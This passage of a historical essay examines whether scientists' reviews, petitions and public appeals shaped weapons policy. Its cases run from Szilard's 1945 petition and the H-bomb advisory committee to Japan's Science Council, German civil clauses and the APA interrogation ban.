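The committee still got a much better hearing than Szilard had. Its advice went to the president, most of the commissioners agreed with it, and in December the plans for the Super looked doomed. But nobody had to respond to the advice, and the secrecy order kept the committee's members from arguing their case in public. The public might have been open to part of it. In a poll from around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent supported building the Super and 18 per cent opposed it. Yet about half said they would rather try for an agreement with the Soviet Union first, which was close to what Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

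When Lilienthal brought the committee the news, some members asked whether they should resign, and he urged them not to. A few days later, twelve physicists outside the committee issued a public statement. Oppenheimer stayed on, and was questioned about his advice in 1954, at the hearing that examined whether he was a security risk. In the exchange printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he said the committee had made clear that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. A lawyer then asked whether he had signed a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced", and he conceded that he had. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* describes him reversing that view after Teller's work in 1951 had made clear that the bomb could be built.

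The government withdrew his clearance. The bomb was only one of the issues in the case, but anyone who later joined such a committee had reason to hesitate before putting a moral objection in writing.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York later judged, perhaps rightly, that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The United States had tested its hydrogen bomb in 1952, long before he wrote this, and the Soviet Union had since tested one too.

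### Universities as reviewers in Japan

The Science Council of Japan, founded in 1949 to represent the country's scientists, began by declaring in 1950 that its scientists would never take part in research for war. It made a similar vow about research for military purposes in 1967. The Japan Times (2017) traces both statements to scientists' reflection on their cooperation with the government's earlier wars. The council set up no reviewers, perhaps because a flat refusal doesn't seem to need them.

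That changed in 2015, when the Defence Ministry began to fund basic research that might one day be useful for military equipment. A university now had to decide whether, for example, a grant to study a new material counted as military research. The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed the two earlier vows and added a request that every university and research institute create a system to review proposals that might be used for military security research, judging whether they were appropriate "both technologically and ethically".

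The council was clear about who should review the work and when, but much less clear about what standard they should apply. Reviewers were to consider a project's objectives, methods and possible applications, but the council gave no example of a project that should fail. Much of its criticism of the ministry's programme was about scientists' independence. It objected that defence officials, rather than outside experts, managed the research while it was under way.

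The ministry responded with assurances, which Nishiyama (2021) lists in *Academic Research for Defense*. They included promises that it would not restrict publication of the results or classify them as secret, and that programme officers would not interfere in the content of the research. A university could accept these assurances and approve a project without asking what the armed forces would do with the results. Freedom to publish matters a great deal to scientists, but it does not protect the people a weapon might be used against.

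The council couldn't force anyone to comply because the statement was not binding, according to Pacific Sentinel's *Science Council of Japan passes draft statement rejecting military research* (2017). The committee that drafted the statement had wanted all the council's members to vote on it, but the same article reports that the board adopted it without that vote after hearing that the issue could throw the general assembly into chaos. This was a little embarrassing because the statement itself called for sincere discussion across the whole scientific community.

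The ministry's own figures give some idea of what happened next. They come from Japan's Ministry of Defense's *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*, an overview of the programme.

| Fiscal year | University applications | Company applications | University projects selected | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 29 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2016 | 23 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 22 | 55 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 2018 | 12 | 49 | 3 | 10.1 |
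| 2019 | 9 | 59 | 3 | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 9 | 71 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 2021 | 12 | 49 | 5 | 10.1 |
| 2022 | 11 | 55 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 2023 | 23 | 69 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 2024 | 44 | 104 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 2025 | 123 | 134 | 20 | 11.4 |

The council's statement can't explain the whole fall in university applications, from 58 to 9, because the largest drop came in 2016, before the statement. Company applications also fell that year, by about two-thirds, so moral objections at universities can't be the full explanation. The ministry had accepted only 9 of 109 proposals in the first round, including those from public research institutes, which may have discouraged applicants.

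The figures from 2017 onwards are better evidence that the council had some effect. The budget rose about eighteenfold, and company applications jumped from 10 to 55 and stayed around that level or higher. University applications didn't rise, and by 2019 they had fallen to 9. The statement is a likely reason universities held back, though the figures don't separate its effect from a reluctance that went back to 1950.

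The reluctance then faded. University applications doubled in 2023, nearly doubled again in 2024 and almost tripled in 2025. Part of the last increase may reflect money set aside for universities and similar institutions, since 29 of the 49 awards in 2025 came from a subsidy closed to private companies. *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, reported a record 560 applications for fiscal 2026 from all types of applicant, up from 340. It added that the council now considered an absolute separation of civil and military technology unrealistic. This doesn't prove that universities stopped reviewing proposals, since they may have reviewed and approved them.

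In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga rejected six nominees to the council, which no prime minister had done before, and the dispute led to a 2025 law changing the council's legal status. On 1 October 2026 the council ceased to be a state organisation and became a special public corporation, according to Jiji Press' *Kato Elected Science Council Head on Shift to Public Corporation*. It can still make recommendations to the government, but the prime minister now appoints auditors and an evaluation committee to check its finances and activities.

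Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* reported that in July 2026 the government adopted a strategy that includes research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030, as part of a push for defence-related research. A researcher who joins one of these bases could also fall outside a university's own review.

### Civil clauses at German universities

In 1957, the physicists at Göttingen made a promise that covered only their own actions. German universities later tried to make a similar promise on behalf of everyone who worked in them. The University of Bremen adopted a civil clause in 1986, and around seventy German universities and colleges have since adopted one. A typical clause is a sentence or two in a university's basic rules committing its research to civil or peaceful purposes.

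A sentence like that doesn't specify who checks compliance. At many universities, the researcher who wants the grant also judges whether it complies, and there is no penalty for misjudging it. At the Technical University of Darmstadt, researchers can also take doubtful cases to an ethics committee. But a university that forbids a project may conflict with Germany's constitution, which protects the freedom of research. Lawyers disagree about how far a majority in a university senate can restrict what a dissenting professor studies.

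The professor may also have a moral argument. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a German engineer can reasonably believe that it is wrong to refuse to help shoot down missiles. The word "civil" is also unclear, because the same sensor can guide a delivery drone or a weapon. If the clause covers only a project's stated purpose, applicants can avoid it by wording their proposals carefully, but if it covers every possible military use, it could rule out much of the engineering faculty's research.

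State governments can also overrule the universities. North Rhine-Westphalia put a commitment to peaceful aims into its higher education law in 2014 and dropped it in 2019, leaving universities to decide for themselves. In 2024 Bavaria did the opposite of Bremen and prohibited its universities from limiting research to civil uses. Opponents, including the education union GEW, challenged the ban in the state's constitutional court in 2025. That spring, the parties forming Germany's new federal government agreed to remove obstacles to research with both civil and military applications.

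### Psychologists and interrogations

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, psychologists advised American interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and other sites. In 2005 the American Psychological Association, the profession's largest organisation in the United States, set up a task force to consider whether this was ethical. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. After meeting for a single weekend, the task force concluded that psychologists could properly take part in interrogations to help keep them safe, legal, ethical and effective. The association's board quickly made the report official policy, without the usual vote by its council.

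Members who objected gathered signatures for a ballot of the whole membership, and in September 2008 they won it by 8,792 votes to 6,157. Their resolution barred psychologists from working at sites that held people in violation of international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent group protecting human rights.

The result was remarkable for a petition, but the association didn't add the rule to its enforceable ethics code. The rule also depended on a disputed legal question, so anyone who accepted the government's view that Guantánamo was lawful could conclude that the rule didn't apply there.

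The association eventually hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate what had happened in 2005. In July 2015 he reported that its officials had worked with Defense Department officials to keep the ethical guidelines no more restrictive than the department's existing rules. Several people he criticised rejected this account and sued. A month after his report, the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations, whether or not the site was legal.

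This time the Pentagon reacted, sharply reducing psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo by the end of 2015. In January 2016 it asked the association to reconsider the ban, but the association kept it.

So a professional body with no authority over the Pentagon did change the Pentagon's conduct, but only very late. In 2009 President Obama had restricted interrogators to the methods in the Army's published manual, so by 2015 the government had less need of the psychologists' help. The Pentagon had also easily got round an earlier objection. When the American Psychiatric Association told its members in 2006 to stay out of interrogations, the Pentagon said it would try to rely on psychologists instead.

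### Independence, power and standards

The psychologists' task force is a clear example of capture, in which the organisation under review gains control of the reviewers. The obvious remedy is to stop the sponsor from choosing the reviewers, though letting it choose them does not always lead to capture. The government chose the General Advisory Committee from people who had spent years building or planning atomic weapons, and they voted against the weapon that the military wanted.

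One difference may be how the reviewers earned their living. Conant ran Harvard, DuBridge ran Caltech, and Fermi and Rabi were Nobel laureates with university posts, so they could displease the Defense Department without endangering their careers. Several members of the psychologists' task force worked for the department. A sponsor may need to help pick reviewers because they need security clearances, but it should avoid picking people whose careers it controls.

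Giving reviewers a veto would stop a president from ignoring them as Truman did. It would also hand a decision about national defence to people voters can't remove, which is the main objection of those who think elected government alone should decide. A milder change would be to require the president to answer the reviewers' main objections in writing before work could start. The government would publish the exchange once secrecy allowed. Truman, who approved the Super in a seven-minute meeting, might still have built it, but he would have had to explain why he didn't first try the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed.

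A good standard is harder to find. The petition offered none, and the Science Council of Japan asked only whether research was appropriate. The psychologists' 2015 rule was far more precise, but it banned a whole type of work, so nobody had to review individual cases, including any in which a psychologist might have prevented abuse.

A ministry with a radar that sees through walls would face the same difficulty. If its review panel had to decide whether each use was "proportionate", the police could usually argue that it was. A rule that officers may never look into a home without a judge's warrant would leave the panel little to decide on most days, but someone would still have to decide whether officers could use the radar without a warrant in an emergency, such as when a child is trapped in a burning house.

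## Whether the 1945 appeals reached those who decided, and could have mattered

Truman almost certainly never saw the July 1945 petition before the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It arrived at the War Department five days before the first attack, and an official put it in a secret file. A few other people told Truman or his advisers that they objected to the plans, but the plans went ahead, so the petition might have failed even if it had reached him.

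### Szilard tries the White House

In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt. He warned that using the bomb could start an arms race with Russia, and asked for a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could give the government their views. Einstein gave him a letter of introduction, although secrecy prevented Szilard from telling him what the memorandum was about. Eleanor Roosevelt offered Szilard an appointment on 8 May. Szilard then showed the memorandum to Compton, expecting a scolding for going over his head, but Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Less than five minutes after Szilard returned to his office, Compton's assistant came in and told him that Roosevelt had died.

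Szilard knew many people who could reach Roosevelt but nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that a project this large must employ someone from Kansas City, where Truman had made his career, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary, Matt Connelly, read the memorandum, agreed that it was serious, and said Truman wanted Szilard to see James Byrnes at his home in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard took Walter Bartky and Harold Urey with him.

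The meeting went badly. Szilard said Russia might soon have atomic weapons, and Byrnes replied that, according to General Groves, Russia had no uranium. Byrnes thought Congress would want to see something for the two billion dollars the project had cost. He also thought a display of American power might make Russia easier to deal with in Eastern Europe, and remarked that Szilard, as a Hungarian, would surely not want Russian troops to stay in Hungary. Szilard was worried that Russia and America might both be destroyed, and felt Byrnes had lost all sense of proportion.

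The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states that Byrnes flatly refused to show Truman the memorandum. Szilard didn't mention a refusal in his own account, only his growing certainty that he couldn't get through to Byrnes. There is no sign that the memorandum went any further. Byrnes, whom Truman trusted and would soon make secretary of state, had read it months before the bomb was ready and disagreed with it.

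### How the Army stopped the signatures at Oak Ridge

By July Szilard had turned to collecting signatures for a petition. Eugene Wigner, who had signed in Chicago, carried a copy to Oak Ridge. According to the writer Peter Wyden, whom Gest quotes, 88 physicists and chemists had signed and many more were ready to when the military authorities banned further circulation. A colonel "bawled out" Wigner. The Army's stated reason was that the petition broke security by hinting that the bomb was nearly ready.

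Gest went through the petitions in the National Archives and found 67 Oak Ridge names, not 88. He counted about 150 signers across the Chicago and Oak Ridge versions. Many more would probably have signed if the Army had not cut the collection short at Oak Ridge and if Teller had circulated the petition at Los Alamos. Secrecy also reduced the number of possible signers, because many of the project's workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

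This gave the Army's objection some force at Oak Ridge, where a stray copy of the petition could have told many people what the plants were for. It had less force at Chicago. When officers there accused Szilard of revealing that the bomb existed, he replied that the physicists already knew what they were working on. He refused to withdraw the petition there, saying that the Constitution, which he had been expected to study as a naturalised citizen, protects the right to petition the government.

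### Thirteen days to the War Department

Szilard then had to decide how to get the petition to Truman. An **official channel** is the chain of superiors through which an employee's message must pass to reach the person who decides. Szilard distrusted it. He suspected that someone along the way would file the petition until the war was over. But James Franck and several others would support it only if it went that way, and to his later regret he gave in. (The museum has Groves insisting on the channel. He may have, but Szilard blamed his colleagues' scruples.)

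On 19 July Szilard gave the papers to Compton. They included an envelope addressed to the President, with a request that only the person authorised to open Truman's mail should open it. Compton passed everything to Colonel Nichols on 24 July and urged him to be quick. Nichols sent the bundle to Groves the next day, and Groves kept it until 1 August, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office. Gest examined the envelope decades later and found that it had been roughly torn open and bore no official mark of receipt.

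Alice Kimball Smith, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote in a 1958 article that Compton forwarded the petition on 17 July, but that is the date typed on the petition. The covering letters of 19, 24 and 25 July are better evidence of when it was passed along.

Nichols recommended sending the papers to Truman, "with the proper comments", and told Groves that this would make it easier to confine scientists with political ideas to the proper channels. This was shrewd, because people are more likely to use an official channel if they think it works. Nichols had no sympathy for Szilard, and in *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview* (Groueff, 1965) he called him a troublemaker who had spent most of his time at Chicago wandering around taking notes.

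Groves left no known explanation for holding the papers, but it's a fair inference that he delayed the petition on purpose, because he could move documents quickly when he wanted to. His report on the first atomic test was dated 18 July, and a courier delivered it to Stimson at Potsdam, in Germany, on 21 July, according to documents Wellerstein collected in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Stimson promptly took it to Truman. At that speed, the petition would have reached Potsdam around 22 July, three days before the order to bomb and four days before the Allies published their terms.

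Accounts also disagree about where Stimson was when the petition reached his office. The museum puts him in Europe with Truman, and so does Gest in one passage, but elsewhere Gest says Stimson had returned from Potsdam on 30 July. A return by 30 July fits the other evidence better. That day, a telegram from Washington conveyed Stimson's request that Truman approve the public statement about the bomb, and Truman addressed his reply to the Secretary of War. Stimson was most likely in Washington on 1 August, so his staff could have shown him the petition, but it is unknown whether they did. Gest found no comment on it by Stimson, then or later.

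### Captain Arneson's reasons

In a memorandum for the files dated 24 May 1946, R. Gordon Arneson, the officer who had kept the Interim Committee's minutes, explained the decision not to forward the petition. His two main reasons were that the proper authorities had already "fully considered and settled" the use of the bomb, and that the project's scientists had had an adequate opportunity to give their views to the Interim Committee through its Scientific Panel. He concluded that sending the papers to the White House would serve no useful purpose, "particularly since the President was not then in the country". He didn't say who made the decision. Gest says George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, put the papers in the secret file.

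Officials did regard the matter as settled, and the order to bomb had gone out a week earlier. But the scientists were petitioning the president to reopen the question, and only he could do so. If a president's staff withhold every request to reconsider a settled decision, he can't find out that anyone wants him to.

The claim about the Scientific Panel is weaker. Its four members had told the committee in June that their colleagues disagreed, but that was a month before the final petition, and the four had sided with military use. Arneson also undermined the claim himself. In *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, he recalled to Johnson (1989) that Stimson did not ask the Interim Committee for its opinion on using the bomb, because he considered that a matter for himself and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, to take to the President. The committee did make a recommendation,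 so this account can't be complete. But if Stimson saw things that way, scientists who spoke through the committee were addressing a body with little say in the decision.

Truman's absence was no obstacle either, since Stimson's office could evidently reach him at Potsdam if it thought the papers mattered. Arneson flew there in the last days of the conference to deliver the President's draft statement on the bomb. When he learned in Paris that the airfield near Potsdam had no landing lights, he telephoned Byrnes, and soldiers lit the field with drums of burning oil. He handed over the statement about half an hour before Truman's party was due to leave.

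Arneson also misdescribed the petition in the War Department's records as urging that the bomb not be used in the present war. That roughly matches Szilard's version of 3 July, but Szilard had since made the request conditional.

For years almost nobody knew what had become of the petition. A 1946 New Zealand newspaper report, Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb*, said a former college head had told an Oxford meeting that Truman received the scientists' appeal at Potsdam and left the decision to Compton. In 1960 Szilard told *U.S. News & World Report* that he wouldn't be too surprised if the petition had never reached Truman. In 1963 the journalists Knebel and Bailey confirmed in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* that it had not, after spending two years getting the Manhattan Project's files cleared for release.

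Szilard joked about the petition in a short story in which Russian occupiers try him as a war criminal. He offers the petition in his defence, but the prosecutor has it struck from the record on the grounds that Szilard should have known better than to send it through General Groves.

### The poll of 150 scientists

Compton's package of 24 July also contained the results of a poll. He had asked Farrington Daniels, by then director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the scientists there thought. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported that he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups. Each voter put the number of one option in an envelope. The 150 who voted were about two-thirds of the academic staff, excluding the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division.

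| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most effective militarily in bringing prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
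| 4. Demonstrate the weapon publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

No option won a majority, but people on every side have found one by adding options together. In his 1987 memoir, Nichols added options 1 and 2 (92 votes) and wrote that 61 per cent had favoured using the bomb against Japan "in a military setting". In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added options 2 and 3 (108 votes) and reported that 72 per cent wanted a demonstration and a new chance for Japan to surrender. Gizmodo's *Take the Same Ethics Poll That Manhattan Project Scientists* combines options 1, 2 and 3 (131 votes) to give 87 per cent for some sort of military use. An opponent of the bombing could add options 2 to 5 (127 votes) and say that 85 per cent had rejected immediate use in the most effective way, though none of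 these three sources did so.

All four totals include the 69 people who chose option 2, and nobody can be sure what they meant. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay, an attack on a naval base full of sailors, or even the bombing of Hiroshima. The question's wording doesn't settle this. As quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists, We Might Not Need to Observe*, it referred to "any new weapons that may develop" and did not mention atomic bombs or cities.

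Compton's own preference is an example of the difficulty. He told Nichols that option 2 was strongly favoured and was also his own choice. Yet in June he had joined the rest of the Scientific Panel in seeing no acceptable alternative to direct military use. He may have changed his mind in five weeks, or thought that a military demonstration was a direct military use.

In his letter to Groves, Nichols cited the 15 and 46 per cent as evidence that the better-informed scientists supported the existing plans. Gest is right to call this account inaccurate. Even if the people who chose option 2 would have accepted an attack like the one on Hiroshima, they also wanted a pause afterwards to give Japan another chance to surrender, and the order of 25 July provided for no pause.

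The 72 per cent figure is the easiest to defend, because options 2 and 3 both required a new chance to surrender before full use. However, it combines people who might have accepted Japanese deaths in a demonstration with people who wanted the demonstration held in America. Both groups wanted something close to what the petition asked for, which was to hold back at first, offer Japan a chance to surrender, and use the bomb only if Japan refused. The 87 per cent figure is arithmetically correct, but five in six of the people it counts wanted Japan to have that chance before full use.

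The transcription of Daniels's report dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) is headed Thursday, 19 July. The vote most likely took place a week earlier, on Thursday, 12 July, since a typed 2 is easily misread as an 8 and Ptak (2008) also places the poll before the atomic test of 16 July. If so, the 150 were choosing how to use a weapon that had not yet been tested.

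### What the signers risked and what happened to them

Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard before the petition had left Chicago. On 4 July, the day after the petition's first version was dated, he wrote to Lord Cherwell in London to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in Washington in May 1943. He explained that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security". Dannen, who reproduces the letters in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, notes that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had revealed secrets at that meeting.

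Cherwell's reply was no use to him. Cherwell remembered Szilard's security as "good to the point of brusqueness". When he once asked about something that came out of their work together at Oxford, Szilard declined to discuss it because he now worked for the American government.

The letters about this inquiry are dated 4 and 12 July, before the bombings, but the museum places the inquiry after them, as punishment for the petition. Groves didn't mention the petition in his letter, and he already had other grievances, including the patents and the visit to Byrnes. The timing suggests that the petition was on his mind but doesn't prove it.

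The evidence about the other signers is thinner. The Army's two lists that marked each Chicago signer "Important" or "Not Important" also give the dates when many of them left the project. In his notes to the Szilard petition, Dannen dates one list to late 1945 and the other to late 1946, which shows that the Army kept track of the signers for more than a year. Dannen concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation, but this is an inference, because the lists don't show that the Army dismissed anyone. Many people left the project when the war ended, so a departure date alone means little, and "Important" might mean important to keep.

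The museum's statement about signers who could not get security clearances would be much stronger evidence of reprisals, but it includes no names or numbers. Establishing a reprisal would require finding an official who refused a clearance and cited the petition as a reason.

Some signers clearly stayed in favour with officials. In the 1965 interview, Nichols disparaged Szilard but called Wigner "tops", even though Wigner had signed the petition and carried it to Oak Ridge. Gest, another signer, received a certificate of appreciation for his part in making the bomb, bearing Stimson's signature and the date 6 August 1945.

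The Army's suppression of the petition is much better documented. After Hiroshima, Szilard told the responsible officer in Chicago that he was going to declassify it, and the officer did not object. As a courtesy, Szilard also informed Connelly at the White House, who telegraphed on 25 August that he had presented the matter to the President for a decision. If he had, Truman heard about the petition less than three weeks after the first bomb. Groves then had the petition reclassified as secret.

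Szilard demanded a written reason. Captain James Murray, an intelligence officer, replied on 27 August in a three-page letter stamped secret. Murray said he couldn't know Groves's thinking, but assumed the concern was that readers might conclude there had been dissension among the scientists that might have slowed the work. Szilard complained to the president of the University of Chicago that the Army's definition of "secret" covered information that might injure the prestige of a government activity. Japan had stopped fighting and the bomb was public knowledge, so it is hard to see what the Army could have been protecting besides prestige.

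In Szilard's recollections, the editors say the government declassified both versions on 23 July 1957. Gest says September 1958. The editors' date is more exact, and it fits a note that Szilard got his original copy back in 1957. Murray's letter stayed secret until May 1960.

### If Truman had read it

The historian Barton Bernstein thinks the petition had no chance. By 1945, he argued, the project's momentum was too great and the assumptions behind it too strong for anyone to reverse course. In his view, Truman never questioned the assumption that the country would and should use the bomb. Robert Norris, in Burr's collection, similarly describes Truman as deciding not to override existing plans. Knebel and Bailey report that Groves compared Truman to "a little boy on a toboggan". In Groves's view, nobody ever asked the President to approve the bombing, and Truman could only have stopped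 it. Gest, who had signed the petition in the hope of at least sparing inhabited cities, came to agree with Bernstein.

The fate of other objections supports this view. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two most powerful science administrators in Washington, urged Stimson to demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan. By June 1945 both were on the Interim Committee, which recommended using it without warning. In May General Marshall said that the Japanese should have adequate warning, but nobody acted on that. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, dissented from the committee's advice and told Truman in person that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Truman assured him that he had considered the question of invasion carefully. A letter from O. C. Brewster, who had worked on the production of bomb material and thought the weapon "must not be permitted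 to exist on earth", apparently reached the President too.

Seventy scientists whom Truman had never heard of were unlikely to change the plan if a general, an under secretary and the government's chief science advisers could not.

Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that Truman did not merely go along but made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. If they are right, the petition hardly had a better chance of persuading him, since he chose the bomb for reasons the signers knew little about.

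In recent work, Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman understood poorly what was going to happen. According to Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein thinks Truman took part in only one real decision, which was to support Stimson in removing Kyoto, the old capital, from the list of targets. Stimson exaggerated the difference between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and Truman came away believing that the bomb would hit a military installation.

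Wellerstein's main evidence is Truman's journal for 25 July, the day of the order to bomb. Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, "not women and children", and that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein takes him at his word, though many historians have assumed that he was deceiving himself or posterity. Wellerstein told Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the final order. He also doubts that Truman expected two bombs within days of each other. A telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July said the first bomb "of tested type" would be ready around 6 August and the next around 24 August. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima.

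On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing stopped. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, noted in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids". The same day Marshall wrote on a memo from Groves that nobody could release the next bomb over Japan without the President's express authority. Groves had expected to have it ready within about a week.

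Wellerstein acknowledges that this is an interpretation. It is open to doubt because records of what people told Truman are incomplete, and Truman may have been reassuring himself when he wrote that the target was purely military. His later statements don't settle the question. In December 1945 he drafted a speech that called the bomb a force "for the wholesale slaughter of human beings", but at a press conference years later he described it as just an artillery weapon and said that using it "was not any decision that you had to worry about".

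If Wellerstein is right, though, momentum explains less than Bernstein suggests. The atomic bombing stopped as soon as Truman ordered it, with another weapon nearly ready. Stopping was much easier on 10 August than it would have been in July, because Japan had just offered to surrender if the Emperor kept his position. But even in July, officials could change the plan when someone with access to the President cared enough. Stimson saved Kyoto that month by persistently pressing the case over Groves's objections.

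Telling Truman that Hiroshima was a city full of civilians might have made a difference, but the petition he should have received was poorly suited to doing that. Its main request was that Japan be given published terms and a chance to surrender, and Truman thought he was about to provide both. In the same journal entry he wrote that he was sure the Japanese would refuse the coming warning, "but we will have given them the chance". The signers also asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities, and he could have felt that he had done this too, by sparing women and children.

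Szilard's first version would have been harder to read that way, because in it he called atomic bombs primarily a means of annihilating cities. He cut the phrase to attract more signatures. In the final version he warned of the danger to cities everywhere after the war, but did not mention what the bomb would do to a Japanese city that summer.

Even the blunter text might have failed. Truman had grumbled "I don't like to read papers" when Groves briefed him in April, and at Potsdam he had Byrnes and Stimson beside him to explain away any petition. Either version was very unlikely to keep the bomb out of the war, since Truman wrote on 25 July, without expressing doubt, that the country would use it by 10 August. It is a little more likely that the blunter version would have led him to ask what was in Hiroshima or how many bombs were coming. If he had learned the answers in July, he might have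 changed the target or insisted on approving each attack himself, as he did after Nagasaki.

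## When public appeals by scientists were followed by a change of policy

After the war, scientists could publish their objections instead of having to send them through General Groves. Several times, the government later did something close to what they had asked. Admirers usually credit the scientists for these changes.

It is hard to establish whether a public appeal caused the policy change that followed it. Suppose five hundred engineers sign an open letter asking the interior minister to keep wall-penetrating radar out of private homes, and two years later she withdraws it. The letter may have persuaded her, but she may also have run out of money or learned that the radar kept missing small children. Or perhaps critical newspaper coverage prompted both the letter and the withdrawal. People also tend to remember the few appeals that were followed by a policy change and forget the rest.

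If a minister changes a policy after scientists publish a letter, a memo in which her staff discuss the letter would be better evidence of its influence than the order of events. So would a new policy that copies an unusual detail of the letter, or one that she adopted while her advisers still opposed it.

### Civilian control of atomic energy

In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission, allowed military officers on active duty to run the work from day to day, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House committee planned to finish its hearings in one day.

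Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had formed associations to press for civilian control of atomic energy and freedom to discuss basic research. They went to Washington, briefed senators and reporters, and got the committee to hold a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified. The associations soon joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists. They didn't speak for every scientist, since Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi had endorsed the War Department's bill.

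Truman at first supported the May-Johnson bill. He backed away from it during the autumn of 1945, and in February 1946 he publicly favoured a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. Truman signed McMahon's bill on 1 August, and five civilian commissioners took over the atomic energy programme from the Army the following January.

The scientists had allies who supported them for their own reasons. Truman's staff disliked the May-Johnson bill because it would have made it very hard for a president to remove the commissioners. McMahon, a first-term senator, had made atomic energy his specialty and wanted to take the lead on it.

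The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 suggests that the scientists' success depended partly on powerful allies. They got civilian control of atomic energy, which the White House also wanted, but they had few such allies in opposing secrecy and lost on that issue. McMahon's original bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information". After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, senators rewrote it as "Control of Information", with the death penalty for the worst offences.

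The scientists' clearest achievement was probably delaying the War Department's bill. If nobody had objected in October 1945, the House might well have passed it within weeks, before Truman's staff had time to turn him against it.

### A pledge on the hydrogen bomb

On 4 February 1950, four days after Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, twelve physicists released a statement at a meeting in New York. They included Hans Bethe, Victor Weisskopf and George Pegram, the department head who had once sided with Szilard over secrecy. They asked the government to declare that "we shall never use this bomb first", but did not ask Truman to reverse his decision. They said that the only justification for building the bomb was to prevent its use.

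The condition was that the United States publicly promise to use the bomb only if someone had already used one against it or its allies.

Truman did not make the promise. In April, State and Defense officials considered and rejected a pledge not to use atomic weapons first, in a secret strategy review known as NSC-68, though they may not have had the physicists in mind. They expected Moscow to see such a pledge as weakness and America's allies to see it as abandonment. The Soviet Union had far larger armies in Europe, and the United States relied on its nuclear weapons to make up the difference.

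Publicity also had limits. When Bethe wrote about the hydrogen bomb for *Scientific American* that spring, the Atomic Energy Commission demanded cuts and burned 3,000 copies already printed. Bethe later joined the work at Los Alamos, after the Korean War had begun and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a workable design.

No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, which is what the twelve scientists wanted. Hardly anyone credits them with this, and rightly so, because fear of retaliation gave every government a much stronger reason not to use one. Claims that other appeals led to the treaties or presidential announcements that followed them deserve the same scepticism.

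### Linus Pauling and the test ban

In May 1957 Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at Caltech, wrote an appeal with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, who had left Los Alamos after a month. It called for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. The signers argued that every test added to the radioactive fallout people breathed and ate, and would harm the health of some of them and of children not yet born. They also thought a ban would keep more countries from getting the bomb and be a first step towards disarmament.

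About 2,000 American scientists signed Linus Pauling's 1957 appeal to stop nuclear bomb tests within weeks. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a version with more than 9,000 signers from over forty countries.

President Eisenhower told reporters that scientists seemed to be leaving their own fields to join the argument, and that it looked like "almost an organized affair". In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence, summoned Pauling and asked who had helped him collect signatures for his petition. The signers' names were already public, but Pauling refused to name the helpers because he feared they would suffer for it. He refused again in October, and the senators dropped the matter without charging him with contempt. The hearings show that the petition had annoyed some powerful people, but not that it had persuaded them.

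The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

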